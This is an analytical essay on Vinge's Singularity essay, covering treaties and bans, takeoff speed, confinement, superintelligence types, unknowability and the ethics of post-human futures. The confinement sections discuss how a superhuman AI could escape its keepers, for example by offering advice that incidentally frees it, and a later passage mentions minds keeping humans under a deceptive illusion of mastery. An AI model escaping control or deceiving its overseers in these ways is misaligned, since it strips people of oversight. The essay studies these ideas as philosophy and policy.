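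Weapons treaties are a closer comparison, and they suggest that verification makes a large difference but does not make cheating impossible. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a huge biological weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature two months before Vinge's talk, has inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, though Syria had used chemical weapons after joining.

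An agreement on AI would be easier to verify than Vinge could have expected in 1993, because the leading models depend on huge data centres and on chips from a few manufacturers. Verification would get harder over time, since better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

Nobody has yet tried anything like a ban. The policy newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), described three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow. Vinge's argument is strongest against a purely American law, because other countries would be free to continue. The main international effort that autumn, the Paris Call of 9 November, attracted six countries and ten companies but not the United States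 or China. The Next Web reported that it set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. This fits Vinge's pessimism but doesn't confirm it, because we can't tell whether a ban would fail if governments never attempt one.

Chalmers was less sure than Vinge that competition would keep AI development going. He thought that if an intelligence explosion was possible but didn't happen, the most likely reason was that people, or the machines themselves, lacked the motive to continue or actively prevented it.

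### Hard and soft takeoff

Vinge thought people could still choose the initial conditions of the Singularity. "We are the initiators," he wrote, adding that even the largest avalanche starts with something small. He admitted, though, that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge thought the value of planning might depend on how fast the takeoff was. A hard takeoff, which he put at a few hundred hours, would leave almost no time to correct a mistake. The worst version he could imagine was a race between two nations with secret projects for superhuman power. Decades' worth of espionage might be squeezed into the last few hours, and both sides might surrender human judgement to some very destructive goal. A soft takeoff, lasting decades or even more than a century, would leave room for experiment.

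In his talk to the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and suggested that it might also begin with an innocent experiment or a commercial product. He changed his definitions too. A hard takeoff now took perhaps less than 100 hours, and a soft one only had to last years. A five-year transition would count as soft by the 2005 definition but falls between hard and soft in the 2003 notes, and it would leave far less time for planning than the word "soft" suggests.

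Vinge still thought a ban on research would be futile. He recommended public work on Intelligence Amplification (IA), which might help researchers keep up with events and bring in many thoughtful people to watch over them. He hoped that spreading the benefits widely would reduce the danger from a small enhanced elite. He acknowledged that none of this would necessarily slow the transition. The competition that made him give up on a ban also makes the arms race he described more likely, and he never explained how people could resist that competition enough to get a soft takeoff but not enough to stop.

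### Could people confine a superhuman mind?

Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous. But he thought people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine what they produced and use it safely. This is appealing because people can check the machine's work instead of having to trust the machine, and checking a design is often easier than inventing one.

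Drexler's book applied the same approach to assemblers, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains that in his "sealed assembler lab", a wall one centimetre thick would be to a device a thousandth of a millimetre across what a wall kilometres thick is to a person. Researchers could try almost anything inside. The wall would keep the assemblers in while letting out knowledge, which is all the researchers want. Confining a superhuman mind is different because the knowledge that comes out may itself be dangerous.

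Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical." He asked his audience to imagine being locked at home, with limited access to data from outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that a prisoner in that position could get free over a period of years. He called a mind of this kind, human in nature but much faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would also differ in quality, so his example used the kind that would be easier to confine.

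Five years of the prisoner's time last about 158 seconds outside. A master who takes one minute to answer a question keeps the prisoner waiting for nearly two years. Vinge thought such a mind would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would give it about 57,500 years, more than ten times the length of written history. If it lasted only as long as a human life, less than an hour would pass outside.

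In the NASA text, the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally" set it free, whereas in the magazine version it simply finds a way to escape. The magazine version is weaker because it leaves out the masters' dilemma. They built the prisoner for its advice, so refusing all of it would defeat their purpose.

The story also depends on the prisoner wanting to leave. Readers assume this because they imagine being locked up themselves, and humans evolved a strong dislike of confinement that a machine need not share. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that researchers typically pictured a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of very capable AI as a collection of services, each doing a particular task. A translation service, for example, has no obvious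 reason to want freedom. This is a good objection to Vinge's claim that confinement fails intrinsically, but a weaker one to the claim that it would fail in practice. Systems that pursue goals over long periods are useful and companies now sell them, and more freedom of action would help with many goals.

The prisoner would also have very little information. If the house receives 1,000 bits a second, then in the 158 seconds that the prisoner experiences as five years, it would receive 158,000 bits, or about ten pages of text about its masters. The faster it thinks, the less it learns for each year of thought. Vinge's prisoner seems formidable partly because readers assume that it already knows what they know about houses and people. A mind that grew up knowing nothing about humans would find it much harder to escape. But developers have trained today's models on an enormous share of what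 people have written, so no one can rely on that ignorance as a protection.

Reasoning is also limited when it can't be tested. The prisoner could do a great deal of mathematics in five years, since mathematics needs no laboratory. But a thousand years of reasoning from the same ten pages may not be enough to work out how a particular person will react. Max More made a similar point in the 1998 exchange, writing that very fast human-level minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Vinge was right that a fast prisoner has a large advantage, but "little doubt" is too strong without some account of what the prisoner knows and how often it can try.

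Current models are nowhere near a million times human speed. They often write about thirty times as fast as people talk, and at that rate five years of human thought would take two months. People have connected them to the Internet anyway, because a connected model is more useful, and competition contributed more to this than the models' cleverness did.

### Rules built into the mind

The other form of confinement is to build rules into the mind itself, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought competition would work against this, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competitors would then prefer the more dangerous machine.

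The pressure Vinge identified is real, but safer machines don't always lose, because safety and ability don't always conflict. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained to follow instructions over those from an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Buyers generally want a machine that does what they ask. Governments can also change developers' incentives, for instance by making them pay for the harm their models do. But the dilemma remains wherever a rule forbids something profitable or a developer can gain by skipping a slow check.

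Chalmers worked through confinement more carefully than Vinge did, and he became less hopeful as he went. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk in which he said he thought simulated evolution was the most likely way to reach superhuman AI. The evolution could take place inside a virtual world that humans created and monitored, which he thought would also be the safest route. His ideal was a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing leaves the virtual world until people decide to let it out.

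In 2010 he concluded that the ideal was unattainable. A virtual world that had no effect on ours would be pointless, and observing it is enough to affect us. A proper seal would also have to keep out information about us, and even the design of the virtual world might reveal some. He thought that a mind far above the human level would almost certainly get out if it wanted to.

Chalmers still saw some use for confinement. He distinguished minds at about the human level, minds somewhat above it and minds far above it, and he thought that people might well be able to study the first two for a while without giving them control over our world. Vinge's example doesn't cover these intermediate cases, because his prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailers from the start. If machines pass the human level gradually, there could be a period in which imperfect confinement is worth having,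 and a slower takeoff would make it longer. Chalmers also considered what the jailers owe the prisoner, which Vinge did not discuss. If the minds in the virtual world were conscious, Chalmers wrote, switching it off would be a form of genocide.

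## Strong superhumanity and the bad and good futures

The prisoner in Vinge's argument against confinement was only a very fast human. To show why speed might matter less than other differences between minds, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. By analogy, a strongly superhuman mind would have ideas that no human could reach, however long they thought. Vinge believed that we can best guess what the world will be like after the Singularity by imagining such minds.

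Moravec took nearly the opposite view in the panel discussion printed in NASA's proceedings. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked why programs that learned from the real world would become smarter than people and not just faster. Moravec replied that a mind like ours but faster *is* smarter, because it can finish problems that we run out of time for. He said that people with enough paper and sharp pencils can handle problems of almost any size, given the time. Landis answered that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity, not for how fast he did it, and that the discovery would still have been impressive if it had taken fifty years. Moravec said that Einstein had found the one right answer in a sea of possibilities.

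Moravec and Vinge disagree less than they seem to, because Moravec was talking only about minds "like us". A dog can't write down a half-finished problem and come back to it, so extra time helps a dog much less than it helps a person. The remaining dispute is whether any mind could surpass humans as humans surpass dogs. Moravec's example of pencils gives some reason to doubt it, since a patient person with a pencil could in principle carry out any computation that a machine can. But someone who worked through a superhuman mind's calculations by hand would produce good answers without understanding them, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

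The dog example also gives individual humans too much credit, because much of the gap between a dog and a physicist comes from what people have learned from each other. People with brains much like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anybody invented writing. One of them, living alone for a thousand years without books, would probably not have discovered calculus.

Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually build the other two, so a mind that is only faster might lead to the kind Vinge meant. Vinge's weak superhumanity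 is the speed form. His strong superhumanity combines the other two, because he expected such a mind to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents.

Vinge expected these minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. In a workshop paper in the NASA proceedings, Moravec estimated that fewer than 10^15 bits would encode a human brain. Sending 10^15 bits at the speed of speech, roughly 40 bits a second, would take some 800,000 years, but at a trillion bits a second it would take 17 minutes. At the faster rate, a mind could send another mind a copy of itself instead of only a description. Vinge therefore expected minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand.

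Engineers already do something similar with software. Companies run thousands of copies of the same language model at once. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of several versions of a model, each trained slightly differently, and often got a more accurate model than any of the originals. This works whether or not the models have anything like a self, so we can learn little from it about what merging would be like for a mind that has one.

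### Is that future unknowable?

Vinge called what lay past the Singularity "the unknowable", hidden behind "an opaque wall across the future". He still described some of that future, including its networks, how lesser minds would be used and some of its ethics.

Several contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion objected to Vinge's idea of a wall that blocks our view of the future. Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish, arguing that goldfish can't understand our world mainly because they can't understand anything abstract. Humans have general language, so they can grasp the outline of almost anything that somebody explains in enough detail, and groups of people manage systems that no single member understands. He expected the future to fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has.

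Bostrom pointed out that if nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have reason to try to make it go well. He predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a sphere growing at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. He also expected a superintelligence's goals to depend on what its builders wanted, unless they made a serious mistake. Even a mind that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches would be predictable in one important respect. Bostrom admitted that we might be unable to imagine what life in such a future would feel like.

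Finney (1998), a programmer on the mailing list where the discussion continued, added that even ants can predict some of what humans do. This is true but not very comforting, because ants may learn that crumbs appear near people but won't predict that people will use pesticide on them.

A better defence of Vinge uses the example of chess. A beginner can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this "Vingean uncertainty". We can still confidently predict the outcome a superhuman mind will reach if we know its goal, as we do with a chess program but might not with the minds Vinge imagined.

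In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He also described a superhuman mind much easier to imagine. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would coordinate vast amounts of information outside its consciousness. He added that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death". Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Vinge then restated his milder claim in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, and said he enjoyed speculating about the post-human environment, whose form he had not "specified or restricted".

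So Vinge gave up the wall as an argument, though not as an intuition. That helps the rest of the essay, because his good and bad futures would be pointless if nobody could say anything about what comes after the Singularity.

### The bleak future

Vinge wrote that the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad" if people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity. One possibility was human extinction. He also repeated Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powers might decide they no longer needed citizens.

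But Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome. He drew an analogy to the different ways people treat animals. A post-human world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, inside machines or in the lower workings of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very human, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These creatures might be the closest thing left to humanity. Vinge didn't explain why this might be worse than extinction, but the obvious reason is that these minds might suffer for as long as they were useful.

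Moravec's workshop paper describes how humans might end up in a similar place without being forced. He imagined people who had moved their minds into a vast computer network and had to earn their living there alongside AIs. A human mind with a simulated body would be like someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would first drop the simulated body, then buy better mental parts from the AIs, until what remained could "in no sense" be called human. According to the notes of the discussion that followed, the audience asked whether minds so far beyond us would still have competitive instincts.

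Moravec's argument also counts against part of Vinge's scenario. If human minds are clumsy and expensive to run, nobody would use one to process signals, which simple programs already do well. The scenario is more plausible for work that needs general judgement, where a mind of human ability might be the cheapest option. This would be a moral disaster only if such a mind feels something, and nobody knows how to test for that.

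### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge offered one piece of advice, which he credited to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He thought it might come too late, and said most of his friends didn't believe in it because its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

The ordinary golden rule works partly because the person you help today may help you tomorrow. Good's rule lacks that incentive, because you help a rabbit, which can't return the favour, in the hope that a superior who owes you nothing will be kind to you. Suppose being kind means giving up 1 unit of benefit, and good treatment from a superior is worth 100. You then benefit on average only if your kindness raises your chance of good treatment by more than one percentage point, and it is hard to see why it would.

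Treating our inferiors kindly might lead a superior to treat us kindly if the superior is watching and rewards good behaviour. It might also work if every mind suspects that there is a greater one above it, because each would then face the same choice. Vinge hinted at a third possibility when he wrote that if we could follow the rule, that "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". On this view, our kindness is evidence that powerful minds can be kind, though it doesn't cause a superior to be. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act. If it is, the evidence so far is discouraging, since people kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food.

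Vinge clearly remembered hearing about Good's rule in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had stated it, so he asked readers for help. He still didn't have the reference when he added his notes ten years later. His search had led him to "metalaw", the lawyer Andrew Haley's idea for dealing with extraterrestrials. According to Time, Haley wanted people to do unto others as *they* would have done unto them. Haley's rule differs from Good's because it depends on what the other creature wants and doesn't involve superiors.

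A promising place to look for the rule is a group of articles on extraterrestrial life that Good published from 1964 onwards. The shortened version, Good (1980), in *The Chief Entities*, omits the rule but contains much of the thinking behind it. Good imagined that very old and very intelligent beings, perhaps machines, govern the galaxy and are "sympathetic to all forms of life". He thought they might keep humanity in a kind of zoo, and that we shouldn't complain, since a preserve is better than a jungle. He expected them to reveal themselves soon after we built an ultraintelligent machine, in case we became "obstreperous". He also thought that fear of retaliation would influence our behavior in the galaxy more than ethics would, at least until we matured. In Good's universe, following the rule has the payoff that was otherwise missing, because more powerful beings are watching. Vinge may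 have remembered a sentence from one of the longer versions, or a paraphrase he heard from somebody else.

### The hopeful future and the sinister elite

Vinge then imagined the Singularity people would most want. Humans would become their own successors, and the memory of their roots would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Progress would continue, unlike in Stent's golden age, and people could live as long as the universe lasted.

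The word "appearance" is worrying because the unaltered humans would only believe they were in charge. Their comfort would depend on a deception they could neither detect nor end, and on the continued good will of whoever maintained it.

For humans to become their own successors, Intelligence Amplification (IA) has to come before AI or at least keep pace with it. Vinge had hoped that IA would also be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. He lost confidence in this when he looked back over his proposals. An informal reviewer pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might not do.

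In 2005 Vinge passed on a sharper version from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that if they were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except the last part. To reduce this danger, he proposed public research and widely shared benefits.

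Sharing the benefits of enhancement widely would do more to prevent a dominant elite than to reduce the danger from the evolutionary baggage that makes humans treat competition as deadly. Suppose that one enhanced person in 10,000 would use their new powers to do terrible harm. An elite of a hundred has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million enhanced people would include about a hundred of them. Spreading the benefits is safer only if the other 999,900 can stop them. Vinge had some reason to think they could, because he considered humanity as a whole wiser than any individual, but one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon might use it before the others could respond.

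Machines may also be competitive. At the 1993 panel, Krueger suspected that computers would cooperate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably be the ones whose creators had a reason to make them competitive. If he was right, a machine without an evolutionary past could still acquire some human competitiveness from its makers.

### Living for ever

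Vinge saw a problem with immortality even in the most benign future. He thought a mind that never gained capacity could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. To live indefinitely, it would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it had once been after it had grown great enough.

Vinge's claim that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years has to be about psychology, meaning that a person with a settled character runs out of new things to do, think or care about. The brain would not run out of possible states in that time. A brain of 10^15 bits has 2^(10^15) of them, a number with about 300 trillion digits. A mind that changed state a trillion times a second for 5,000 years would pass through only about 1.6 × 10^23 states,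 few enough for 78 bits to give each a different value. Over an infinite time Vinge's claim is correct, because a finite mind that lives forever must eventually return to an earlier state. He had no firm figure for how long the repetition takes to set in. In 1998 he could imagine living for ten thousand years, and thought he would have to become something much greater only if he were to live for a million or a billion.

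The philosopher Bernard Williams had made the psychological argument in 1973, using a dilemma much like Vinge's. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, who has been 42 years old for three centuries thanks to an elixir. She has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses to take any more. Williams argued that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. She could escape the boredom by changing her character, but it would then be unclear why her present self should want that future.

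John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. Somebody who climbs a mountain to prove that he can may never need to do it again, but people keep returning to good food, music and prayer without tiring of them, provided they leave enough time in between. This is a good answer to Williams's complaint about boredom, but only a partial answer to Vinge. A life of recurring pleasures might well look like a loop from outside, though Fischer's argument suggests that being in the loop need not be bad.

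Derek Parfit is more useful on the other side of the dilemma, growth. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he distinguished direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or keeping an intention, from an overlapping chain of such links. If a mind keeps 90% of its direct links from each century to the next, 35% of the original links survive after a thousand years and only about 0.003% after ten thousand, though the chain never breaks. Parfit thought that these relations matter and that identity itself doesn't, so it is reasonable to care less about a future self as the direct links weaken. In a 1971 paper he had imagined beings that regularly divide and fuse, much as Vinge expected superhuman minds to do.

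But Vinge said that the later being would be "everything the original was", and more. If so, it would keep all the old links and add new ones, so Parfit's reason for caring less would not apply. The original would only become an ever smaller part of the whole. Adults are related in roughly this way to the children they once were, and most feel some tenderness towards that child even though they have kept much less of it. Fellow-feeling could therefore survive growth, depending on what the mind chose to keep.

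### Beyond good and evil?

Vinge ended by noting that his best future resembled his worst, since minds like ours become parts of something much larger in both. He concluded that the new era was "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

Some moral ideas do assume this. If a person makes a promise or commits a crime, then splits into three and merges with a neighbour, it is hard to say who should keep the promise or serve the prison sentence. The discussion after Moravec's workshop raised a similar question, whether murder would be the same if people had back-up copies. But pain still harms a mind that has a fast connection to others. The two futures also differ in ways that the old frame handles easily, such as whether the smaller minds agreed to join,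 can leave and enjoy any of what the larger mind enjoys. Vinge himself still called one future the kindest and the other the worst case.

Vinge did think that some ethics would survive, and he saw its beginnings in Good's rule and perhaps in "rules for distinguishing self from others on the basis of bandwidth of connection". The bandwidth rule has a serious flaw, because a fast connection can still be unfair. A master that could read and rewrite every thought of a captive mind would have a very high-bandwidth connection to it. By Vinge's rule, the captive might count as part of the master, and nobody would be left to object to how the master treated it.
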